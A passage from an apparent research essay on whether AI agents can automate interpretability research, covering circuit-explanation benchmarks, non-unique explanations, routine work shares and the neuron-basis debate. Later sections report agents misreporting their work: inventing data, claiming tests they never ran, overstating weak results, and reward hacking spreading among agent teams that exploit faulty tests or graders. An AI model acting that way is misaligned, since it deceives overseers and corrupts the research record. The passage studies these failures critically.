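Another way to avoid memorised answers is to build new circuits. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* uses 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as counting, sorting or flagging spam words. The programs show what each of the 163 circuit components should do. The study leaves out indirect object identification because agents may remember it.

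Its agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with ablation or patching. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three. It then assigns the component to one of five categories, describes its role and works out what task the whole circuit performs. The table gives the results in per cent for four underlying models. Two AI judges scored the descriptions and the tasks, and the lower of the two scores counted.

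| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category | 74 | 79 | 76 | 67 |
| Quality of description | 46 | 58 | 59 | 25 |
| Correct task | 63 | 75 | 83 | 25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 52 | 93 | 80 | 62 |

The category scores look better than they are, since 72 of the 163 components belong to one category and an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model got only 59% of the available marks. The circuits are also tiny, averaging two components each.

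On a sample of 17 components, people judged that the three strongest models nearly always based their hypotheses on what they had observed. The models more often had trouble testing those hypotheses. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code usually ran, but its tests often left part of the hypothesis unchecked. Newer models should make fewer coding errors, but that won't help when they design the wrong test.

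Testing improved HyVE's results. Without it, the share of tasks that HyVE identified correctly fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini, 10 with Claude, 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. But an agent can also identify the task correctly without testing anything. On 31 of the circuits, Claude Code, which could choose its own method, identified as many tasks as HyVE did with the same Claude model. It intervened on only 15 of the circuits, and in four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. Grading only the final answer would not show whether an agent had tested its explanation. A separate problem is that some agents report tests they never ran.

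The researchers also tried HyVE on a natural circuit with ten components, which Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 got six right and three partly right. Gemini, which had been best at identifying tasks in the artificial circuits, got one right and seven wrong. It often treated a component as a cause of the answer merely because its activations were correlated with the answer, even though it had tools for intervening, which are supposed to prevent this mistake. Ten components are too few to rank the models, but the result suggests that success on artificial circuits may not carry over to natural ones.

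### Many explanations can pass the same tests

Even an agent that ran every test correctly might be left with several explanations. For example, a network might compute XOR, a function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, A and B, is 1. It could compute "A or B" and "A and B", then check that the first is true and the second false. It could also get the same outputs by computing "A without B" and "B without A", then checking whether either is true.

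Méloux and colleagues trained a network to compute XOR. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough to search exhaustively. They found 85 circuits that could each do the task perfectly alone. Each circuit had, on average, about 536 interpretations that treated its neurons as logical steps and fitted their activations, for a total of 45,543 explanations.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for places where the network might carry them out. They tested each candidate with *interchange interventions*, which copy activations between runs and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms passed perfectly, and there were 159 ways of matching them to the network's neurons.

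Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical number of circuit explanations from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when a network had to learn several logical functions at once, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn a huge number of tasks, so they might have fewer circuit explanations than their size suggests, but nobody can enumerate their circuits to check.

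Yavuz found a milder version in real language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answered questions that take two steps, such as getting from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the villain, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their activations from a question about the hero usually made the model answer "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the model's preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each do so alone. A model can have two mechanisms for the same job, so these subsets aren't necessarily rival explanations. But a researcher who found only one might wrongly conclude that the model depended on it.

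*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers need a map that translates the network's activations into the algorithm's steps. If the map can be as complicated as they like, then under fairly mild assumptions any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network that solves the task. In practice, the network doesn't even need to be able to do the task. Sutter and colleagues matched Pythia models with random weights, which can't do indirect object identification, to a simple algorithm for it. The match passed 100% of the interchange interventions, which shows that a powerful enough map can itself perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network.

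According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle raised a similar worry long ago. They argued that on a naive definition, almost any physical system could count as running almost any program. The theorem suggests that causal requirements, which many people assumed would solve this problem, aren't enough unless researchers also restrict the map.

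### How could an agent choose between them?

One reply is to prefer simple explanations. When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, which can rotate the activations but not process them further, the match came close to perfect only in a fully trained model. Most researchers already work this way. But some concepts may not be stored in a linear form, and there is no agreed way to decide how much complexity to allow. For XOR, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject a quite different explanation.

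Tests on new inputs can eliminate more candidates. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complicated map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, it failed. An agent can easily write new sentences for such tests. But the neurons in Yavuz's study of capital cities had almost the same effect on new questions as on the old ones, yet seemed to carry no information about the cities. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that the chance of finding a false explanation that happens to fit the data rises with the number and complexity of the hypotheses considered. An automated researcher would therefore need stricter tests, because one of its main strengths would be trying thousands of hypotheses.

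Others reply that a useful explanation need not be unique. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations use different terms but make identical predictions. Non-uniqueness poses little problem for pragmatic interpretability. The subtraction that made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave was useful whether or not other directions would also have worked. An agent with a practical goal like this can check its success by measuring the effect.

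This reply is less helpful for Gao's ambitious aim, because two explanations that make the same predictions on every current test may make different predictions about the next model. In mathematics, two different proofs of a theorem can both be correct, so an AI needs to find only one. But an agent that finds two incompatible accounts of how a network computes XOR still has to work out which, if either, is true.

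## How much interpretability work is routine engineering?

Researchers need judgement to choose between two explanations that pass the same tests, but not for much of the work before that, such as loading the model, saving its activations, writing the patching code and plotting the results. The fifth premise is that a large share of interpretability is this kind of *routine research engineering*, meaning the coding, data handling, running experiments and plotting that remain once researchers have settled on a question and a method.

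### Sorting the tasks

Sharkey and colleagues describe the usual circuit study in five steps. Researchers choose a task the model can do and collect texts on which it does that task. They divide the network into parts, usually attention heads and MLP layers. Next they intervene on the parts to find which ones matter for the task, then work out what each of those does. Finally they check how closely the circuit matches the whole model's behaviour, whether any part of it is unnecessary, and whether they have missed an important part.

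Sharkey and colleagues call the fourth step "less formulaic" than the earlier ones. Researchers form a hypothesis by intuition, design an experiment to test it, and repeat the process several times before they are satisfied. Papers usually present only the final description, which makes the work look more orderly than it was.

The third step has been easier to automate. A program called Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) searches for the parts that matter. Later programs search faster, but people still have to define the task.

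Other kinds of study mix the two types of work in much the same way. The table groups the main tasks by the five steps of the blue unit study.

| Step | Routine engineering | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | Collecting earlier papers, checking that the model can do the task | Deciding what is worth finding out |
| Finding components | Loading the model, saving activations, training probes and autoencoders, trying many settings | Choosing which units to study, noticing an odd result |
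| Proposing an explanation | Plotting activations, collecting the passages that activate a unit most, drafting labels | Thinking of a hypothesis and its rivals |
| Testing the explanation | Writing test passages, running ablations and patching, repeating the test on other models | Designing a test that separates the rivals, deciding when to stop |
| Deciding what the result shows | Making figures, drafting the write-up | Deciding whether the result is about the task, the model or the method |

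Some of the routine tasks also involve small decisions that need judgement. For example, a researcher can set neurons to zero or replace their activations with those from another question. Both take about the same amount of code, but in Yavuz's study of capital cities, the choice between them determined whether 12 neurons seemed to store facts.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, made a similar inventory for AI companies. Its *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) lists more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI needs little or no human involvement. If AI might automate two parts of a task at very different times, the inventory lists them separately.

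### How large is the routine share?

Nobody seems to have published data on how interpretability researchers divide their time. Individual projects provide only hints. For example, Christina Lu's team spent a month or two without a settled research question.

The share of routine work also changes as AI takes over some of it. At Goodfire, where every researcher and engineer uses AI tools daily, people now have to spend more of their time planning, writing down their decisions and reviewing what agents have done. If surveyed, such a team would report less routine work than before, partly because agents are already doing it.

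The closest figures cover machine learning research in general, and they measure what agents write rather than how people spend their time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the output of coding agents used by the company's researchers, using Epoch AI's inventory, which has six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. By August every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. Researchers may be doing the planning themselves, or plans may be much shorter than the code that implements them.

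By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work, or about three quarters of the combined hours. The company doesn't expect overall progress to speed up as much as its measures of agent use and output have risen. Agent hours are therefore a poor measure of how much of a study AI has taken over.

### Why the share matters

Suppose AI makes a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The whole study then speeds up by a factor of

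1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If 70 hours of a 100-hour study are routine and AI does that work 20 times faster, those 70 hours shrink to 3.5. The total falls to 33.5 hours, so the study goes about 3 times as fast. The table shows how the result changes with the routine share and the speed of the AI.

| Routine share | AI twice as fast | AI 20 times as fast | AI instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2 |
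| 70% | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 6.9 | 10 |

If 70% of interpretability work is routine and AI already does that part 20 times faster, making AI even faster would speed up the research only slightly. If 90% were routine, the overall speedup would be more than twice as large. Both shares seem plausible, and nobody has the measurements to choose between them.

In the 100-hour example, judgement takes up 30% of the time at first and about 90% once AI has sped up the rest. OpenAI similarly expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' effort and limit further progress.

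The formula treats the time spent on judgement as fixed, but it could rise or fall. If every ten hours of routine work needed one extra hour of human checking, the study would take 40.5 hours and the speed-up would be only 2.5. But cheap experiments can replace some judgement, because a researcher who can test ten hypotheses for a few dollars each doesn't need to work out which is the most promising.

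### How much faster does the routine work get?

The 20-fold figure is only an illustration, but METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured the difference between two AI models on one well-defined job. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave them eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

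This compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. But we can use it in the formula for a team that already uses the older model. If the team spent 70% of its remaining time on similar tasks, the newer model would speed up its research by a factor of about 1.45. At 90%, the factor would be about 1.7.

AI is also much better at some engineering tasks than others. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures from November 2026. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model). Goodfire's engineers did this kind of inference work when they modified the software that runs very large models so that it would record activations. Routine work may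 therefore be easiest to automate on small models, for which researchers already have good tools.

Part of the time an interpretability project takes is spent waiting for computations to run. Draye and colleagues' transcoder took 17 hours to train on eight GPUs, and it would have taken just as long if an agent had written the code instantly. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which draws on interviews with five researchers at leading AI companies, concludes that in a future with 900 times as much mental labour for capabilities research, the computing power needed for experiments would probably hold back progress. Interpretability has less of this problem as long as its experiments stay small.

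### Agents that build and agents that learn

An agent that is good at engineering may still be poor at research. Goodfire distinguishes *developer agents*, which build or fix software, from *experimenter agents*, which try to learn something. A developer agent should produce a program that is efficient and easy to maintain, whereas an experimenter agent should complete an experiment with a valid and informative conclusion, and its code may never be needed again.

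Goodfire wrote in 2025 that most available agents were developer agents. More customers want software than experiments, and most benchmarks test software skills. AI also has far more public material for learning to write good software than for learning to run good experiments. Researchers' habit of leaving failed hypotheses out of papers presumably makes material on experiments even scarcer.

Goodfire built Scribe, the agent that rediscovered a published feature in the genomics model Evo 2, to run experiments. Scribe works in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code, results and notes. The notebook keeps a model loaded between pieces of code, so the agent can fix a faulty piece and carry on. With an ordinary script, a trivial error would force it to start again and repeat several minutes of loading.

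Some of Scribe's other work was closer to carrying out instructions. Given a minimal description of the idea, it compared the activations of the image generator Flux on smiling and frowning faces, then added the difference to new images to change people's expressions. In another experiment, it looked for the neurons that let GPT-2 recite the digits of pi. Finding the ribosomal RNA feature required more judgement, unless the underlying model had already read about that feature.

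Some tasks that seem to need judgement actually need knowledge, which can give agents an advantage over people. For example, Evo 2 seems to behave differently when it processes the DNA sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine learning specialist might not recognise these sequences, but an agent would immediately identify them as stop codons, which mark where a protein ends. Goodfire also found that models were surprisingly good at proposing follow-up experiments, which agents can often run in parallel.

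Other judgements depend on information that an agent doesn't have. A researcher remembers which ideas the team abandoned months ago, what colleagues said about an earlier result, and which leads turned out to be dull. Goodfire thinks agents could follow many promising leads that they leave unexplored because they lack this kind of guidance or intuition. Better records and longer memory could therefore help as much as a more capable model. But Goodfire's agents also tended to be too optimistic about their own results, and more context might not fix that.

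### Epoch AI's test on its own work

In October 2026, Epoch AI ran its first full round of testing AI models on its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It gave six models 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. It graded the results by the standards it applies to its employees, so a score of 100% would mean it could safely hand the task to a model.

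Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. They could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into runnable experiments.

In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra tested other models but gave them so small a token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. An interpretability agent would make the same kind of mistake if it ablated a component badly and reported the damage as a finding about the circuit.

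*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met the employee standard either. The six included the two at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results, so high benchmark scores weren't enough to meet the standard.

Even the October average of 65% may overstate how close the models are to replacing staff, because it includes credit for the easier parts of a task. Hong and colleagues point out that a person would still have to find and correct the mistakes in work that scored 65%. Epoch AI dropped only one task from the test because AI had become good enough at it. That task was making basic charts, which is routine engineering, and the group now partly automates it in its daily work.

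### Is interpretability unusually routine?

Most routine tasks in interpretability also occur in capabilities research. Researchers in both fields load models, prepare data, try many settings and plot the results. Epoch AI's inventory for AI companies covers similar work, and computational biologists and climate scientists do much of it too. Having a large share of routine work therefore sets interpretability apart from laboratory science, where some of the routine work involves handling samples, but not from other computational research.

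The work that AI leaves to people also looks similar across fields. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists in seven fields. When developing a specific research question, the scientists typically supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. They followed up on about a third of the AI's answers, and more often when the request required greater expertise. When exploring more broadly, though, they often asked the AI what to investigate.

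Capabilities research also needs more than good engineering. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents tried to discover a new training technique as good as a recently published human one that the models had never seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of GPU time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the human technique's improvement. They could run plenty of experiments, so they probably fell short on ideas or on learning from the results.

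Interpretability may be less routine than other fields that AI could automate early, because engineering becomes routine only once researchers agree on a method. Sharkey and colleagues argue that the field still divides networks into the wrong parts and lacks reliable measures of faithfulness. They also warn of "streetlight interpretability", which means studying behaviours because they are easy to define and analyse. Attempts to explain arbitrary behaviours have gone less well, so published studies probably make interpretability look more routine than it is. In their view, fully automating the existing procedures wouldn't produce satisfactory explanations. An agent that did all the engineering in a circuit study would finish it much sooner, but the study would still rely on a doubtful division of the network and unreliable measures.

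## Can the work be divided among many AI instances?

With enough hardware, an AI company can run a thousand copies of an agent at once. The copies will finish a study much sooner than one copy would only if the study can be split into parts that can be done at the same time. The fourth premise is that interpretability work can be split this way.

### Ways of dividing the work

The simplest way to divide the work is by neuron or feature. In OpenAI's 2023 project, GPT-4 explained each GPT-2 neuron without any information about the others, so the explanations could have been written all at once.

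A team can also divide the work by circuit. One agent might trace how a model completes "On a clear day the sky is", while another traces how it finishes an acronym. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline that traces circuits through a model's own neurons, and found that neurons describe circuits as sparsely as autoencoder features do. Agents may therefore not need to train an autoencoder first. But two circuits can share components, which the agents may then describe differently.

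Dividing the work *by behaviour* suits pragmatic interpretability. One agent could investigate why a model invents facts and another why it refuses harmless requests, and each answer would be useful without the other. Anthropic's interpretability team is moving towards this kind of work. It used to aim mainly for a full account of how a model's components interact, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that it now focuses more on near-term safety, including finding what caused particular incidents of misbehaviour.

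Finally, a team can give several agents *the same question* and compare their answers.

### Several agents, one question

Goodfire argues that giving several agents the same task works better in research than in software development. When five agents write the same feature of a program, four of them waste their effort, and they may introduce bugs by interfering with each other's code. In research, one useful finding is enough to justify having five agents study the same open question, and agreement between them counts as replication.

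Experiments depend less on each other than parts of a program do, and leaving them unchecked does less damage. When agents write a program too complicated for people to understand, people can no longer change it themselves. An unreviewed experiment doesn't stop anyone from working on a related question, though it causes problems if other agents treat its result as established.

Agreement among agents is stronger evidence when their errors are independent. Suppose each agent finds the right explanation 70% of the time and otherwise falls for the same tempting wrong one. If three agents err independently, all three are right in 34.3% of cases (0.7³) and all three are wrong in 2.7% (0.3³), so when they agree, they are right 93% of the time. If they instead reason identically in half of all cases and independently in the rest, they agree more often, but their shared answer is right only 76% of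 the time.

Copies of one model probably tend to make the same mistakes. In Yavuz's study of capital cities, if ten agents had all tested the neurons by setting them to zero, they could all have reached the same wrong conclusion, that they had found the model's knowledge of capitals. A team could reduce this risk by using different models and requiring different methods.

Goodfire compares research with software, which gives no reason to think interpretability is easier to divide among AI instances than other computational research. Mathematics can be divided in the same way. Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that Google DeepMind set 100 agents to work on 71 mathematical conjectures.

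### From neurons to pairs

GPT-2 XL, the model in OpenAI's project, has 307,200 neurons. A neuron affects the output partly through other neurons, so a full account of the model also has to cover how they interact. The number of pairs is

307,200 × 307,199 / 2 ≈ 47 billion

Neurons in the same layer don't feed into each other, but only about a billion of the pairs are of this kind. At 0.02 cents for an unchecked label, describing every neuron would cost about $61 and describing every pair about $9.4 million. A large company could afford that, but nobody could read all the descriptions. They would also leave out interactions among three or more neurons, and there are almost five quadrillion groups of three alone.

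In most pairs, the neurons presumably influence each other too little to matter, and circuit tracing is a way to find the exceptions. How much work remains depends on how many neurons a model uses at a time. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep active on each token for their predictions to stay almost as good. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number of neurons therefore grew about twentyfold, while the number of possible pairs grew roughly 400-fold, from about 98 million to 41 billion, so adding agents can keep up with the neurons much more easily than with the pairs.

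Someone also has to combine the local descriptions into an account of the whole. An AI working only from short labels may lack the information to do this. McCann found the label "plural nouns" on 101 different features, and an agent could not tell from that label which of them matter in algebra and which in scientific writing. Passing on the full experimental records would avoid this problem, but no current model could read the records for 307,200 neurons at once. A hierarchy of agents could summarise the records in stages, but an early summary might leave out a detail that later turns out to be important.

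The evidence on how well AI assembles descriptions is limited. In the study by Haklay and colleagues, Claude grouped circuit components less well than the experts did, and the circuits had at most 64 components.

Mathematicians have an advantage at this stage because they can build on a proved lemma without repeating the proof, and software can check that the lemmas together imply the theorem. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is Gao's test of whether an explanation can replace part of a model without worsening the model's performance, and every existing technique scores zero on the strictest versions. Even if thousands of agents each produced a plausible description, researchers would still have no reliable way to tell whether the descriptions together form a correct account.

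### Which parts should agents study?

Dividing a network by neuron works only if the neuron is a sensible unit. *Polysemanticity* means that one neuron responds to several unrelated things. A well-known example is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. An agent assigned to that neuron could report both, but it would still have to find out what they had in common or explain why they shared a neuron.

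*Superposition*, the usual explanation for polysemanticity, would be a bigger obstacle. Suppose a model has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, but needs three features. It can give each feature its own pattern of activations, with the patterns pointing 120 degrees apart:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 1 | 0 |
| Contract law | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Tennis | −0.5 | −0.87 |

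A later part of the model detects blue by multiplying the two activations by the numbers in the "blue" row, adding the products and replacing a negative total with zero. The output is 1 for a text about blue and 0 for a text about law or tennis. The scheme works well as long as the features rarely occur together. If a text involves both blue and law, each registers at only half strength.

If two agents each studied one neuron, they would write two confusing descriptions, while one agent that studied both could find three clear features. In a real model, where features might be spread over thousands of neurons, researchers would have to find the features before they could assign them to agents. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) concluded that the neuron was not "a natural unit for human understanding", and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. Agents can divide up an autoencoder's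 features as easily as neurons, but they are then studying an imperfect copy of the model's activations.

### The case for going back to neurons

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who started OpenAI's neuron project and now works at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. Neurons in many newer models can have negative as well as positive activations, and he counts these two sides, or *poles*, separately. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. OpenAI's project had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

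Cammarata thinks most of the remaining mixtures arise because neurons grow offshoots during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only at the end of training might think its triggers were unrelated. He also re-examined InceptionV1, the image model used in much of the early work. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after he made ordinary improvements to the design without changing the model's size or training data.

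If he is right, researchers can skip untangling the network, study its neurons and circuits directly, and "run experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". This would make the work much easier to divide, because every model comes with a ready-made list of units.

The rise from 1.7% to 90% exaggerates the change because the two figures come from different models, tools and standards. Cammarata acknowledges that his estimate depends on how many weak activations to count and on what counts as one job. His software also made mistakes. It listed several unrelated jobs for a neuron that responds to the Titanic, when often the neuron was predicting the word "boat". The software missed this because it analyzed only earlier text. An agent that relied on the same software would have mistaken this for polysemanticity.

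Two papers the following month reported more detailed measurements. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to only a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in these groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though the paper acknowledges that some are genuinely polysemantic.

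AI agents wrote the neuron descriptions by running experiments. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage, though this test was easy because the comparison was with random text. A harder test was to ablate a neuron and replace its strong activations with ones predicted from the description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage, so the descriptions captured much of what these neurons contribute to the model.

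inneratom-ai found the model less sparse when counting an extra group of neurons that is active on every token, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that group included, the model had to keep about 12% of its active neurons to stay within the same 2.9% rise in error, compared with the 7.8% in the original result.

The second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), by Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B pushes the model towards the word "John" in two unrelated questions, one about the author of the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords. An earlier automated description of when this neuron is active doesn't mention John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once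 in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which should make it easier to combine the work of agents that studied different layers. But changing a fact in the model usually required changing many neurons. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so agents could describe them one at a time, but no agent would find the fact itself in a single neuron.

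A team with a practical goal may not need to combine anything. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search pick neurons for a particular purpose. The chosen neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. They usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

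### The critics

Researchers were divided over Cammarata's essay. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the dispute. Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who has defended interpretability in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), called the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. He estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' workings. Neel Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture significantly.

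Cammarata replied that some readers had taken his claims too far and that he was not offering a full solution. He also said it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts called the claim a hunch, which was fairer in October than after the November papers tested parts of it. Hilton's objection is harder to answer. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because someone could know the main function of 90% of a model's neurons and still understand very little of how they work together. If understanding GPT-2 XL meant understanding every neuron and every pair of neurons, perfect descriptions of all 307,200 neurons would be about 0.0007% of the work. This isn't a fair measure because most pairs matter too little, but nobody knows what a fair one would be.

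The audits could also have missed some of what the neurons do. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that Goodfire's results depend on the texts it used, and suggests trying gibberish, malicious prompts and new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. Agents could easily divide up these tests, with each taking one kind of text.

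Even if individual neurons are free of superposition, the connections between them may not be. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a shared list of numbers called the *residual stream*, which later layers read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because the stream needs much more compression. If so, agents could describe neurons separately without much trouble but would have difficulty tracing how one neuron affects another.

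### When agents copy each other

A large team of agents will probably share its results so that its members can build on them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, mostly using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. The agents worked on programming problems that each had one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the faulty test, or they could cheat by writing code designed to pass that test, which the instructions forbade.

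Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who saw these cheats in the record still cheated. The record may have shown agents how to cheat as well as made cheating seem allowed, since it contained code that passed a test they couldn't pass honestly.

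Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no work was marked as accepted or rejected. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Where honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, 12% of agents were cheating after three more rounds, compared with 30% where honest agents stayed silent. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agents cheated.

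Whether agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. But Constantin reports that cheating also spread among the 100 DeepMind agents working on mathematical conjectures. One agent found a way to exploit the grader, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. Despite instructions not to cheat, 14% of the agents did, and a quarter reported the cheating.

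Teams of interpretability agents would be vulnerable to copying each other's tricks for scoring well, because many of the field's metrics give high scores to wrong explanations. If one agent found that vague labels such as "plural nouns" did well on detection, the others would learn the trick from a shared record of high-scoring explanations, and their agreement would look like independent replication.

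Agents meant to check each other's findings should therefore do their own work without seeing those findings. This is easy when several agents answer the same question or each describes its own neuron. It is much harder when they trace connected circuits or build an account of a whole model, because those agents need to read what the others found.

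## Can AI-run studies be trusted without human review?

Agents that build on one another's findings need to know which findings are sound, and a simulation score for each explanation isn't enough. In the study of the blue unit, an agent could describe the unit accurately without answering the study's question of how the model keeps track of the colours of objects in a story. It could choose its test passages after seeing which ones gave good results. Or it could study one small model and present its findings as true of language models in general. A reviewer has to look for all of these faults, and the score wouldn't reveal any of them.

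### Invented data and false discoveries

Goodfire's researchers saw several such faults when they let agents run interpretability experiments. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an agent from finishing, it might invent data and plot the trend it expected to find. Other agents presented weak results as strong ones, describing an F1 score of 0.5 (where 1 is perfect) as "meaningful signal" or emphasising the one input in 100 that had worked. Agents also mistook 100% accuracy caused by a coding error for a discovery, where an experienced researcher would have looked for the error.

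Research has no equivalent of a software test suite, so Goodfire's main remedy is a second agent that critiques the first one's work. One version reviews a finished experiment for errors and flaws in the method. Another watches the experiment as it runs and steps in when the first agent tries to take a shortcut. A third lets a researcher discuss an ongoing session with a different company's model. In one discussion, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. These examples don't show how often critics miss problems. People still had to check the results, and Goodfire called this checking the main bottleneck to running more experiments with agents.

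### An agent that reviews whole studies

Chenhao Tan's group at the University of Chicago tried to automate more of the review. In his 2025 talk, Tan presented MechEvalAgent, which evaluates a study on three criteria. *Coherence* means that the code follows the plan and the conclusions match the results. *Reproducibility* means that the code runs and that another agent can get the same results. *Generalisability* means that the finding holds for a new model, new data or a related task.

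Early tests showed why a reviewer has to read the code. Some agents claimed to have run ablations that their code didn't contain. Others claimed to have tested for causation but had only run checks that couldn't establish it. One agent claimed to have validated its circuit but had only checked that each component was on the list it had been given. Tan also acknowledged that nobody knew how to evaluate the evaluator.

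In their 2026 paper, Bai and colleagues had MechEvalAgent and a human expert review each of 30 interpretability studies using the same checklist. In ten of the studies, an agent tried to replicate a known result. In another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. People had written the other ten. MechEvalAgent and the expert agreed on more than 80% of the checklist items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the researchers stopped MechEvalAgent from running the code or gave it only the written report.

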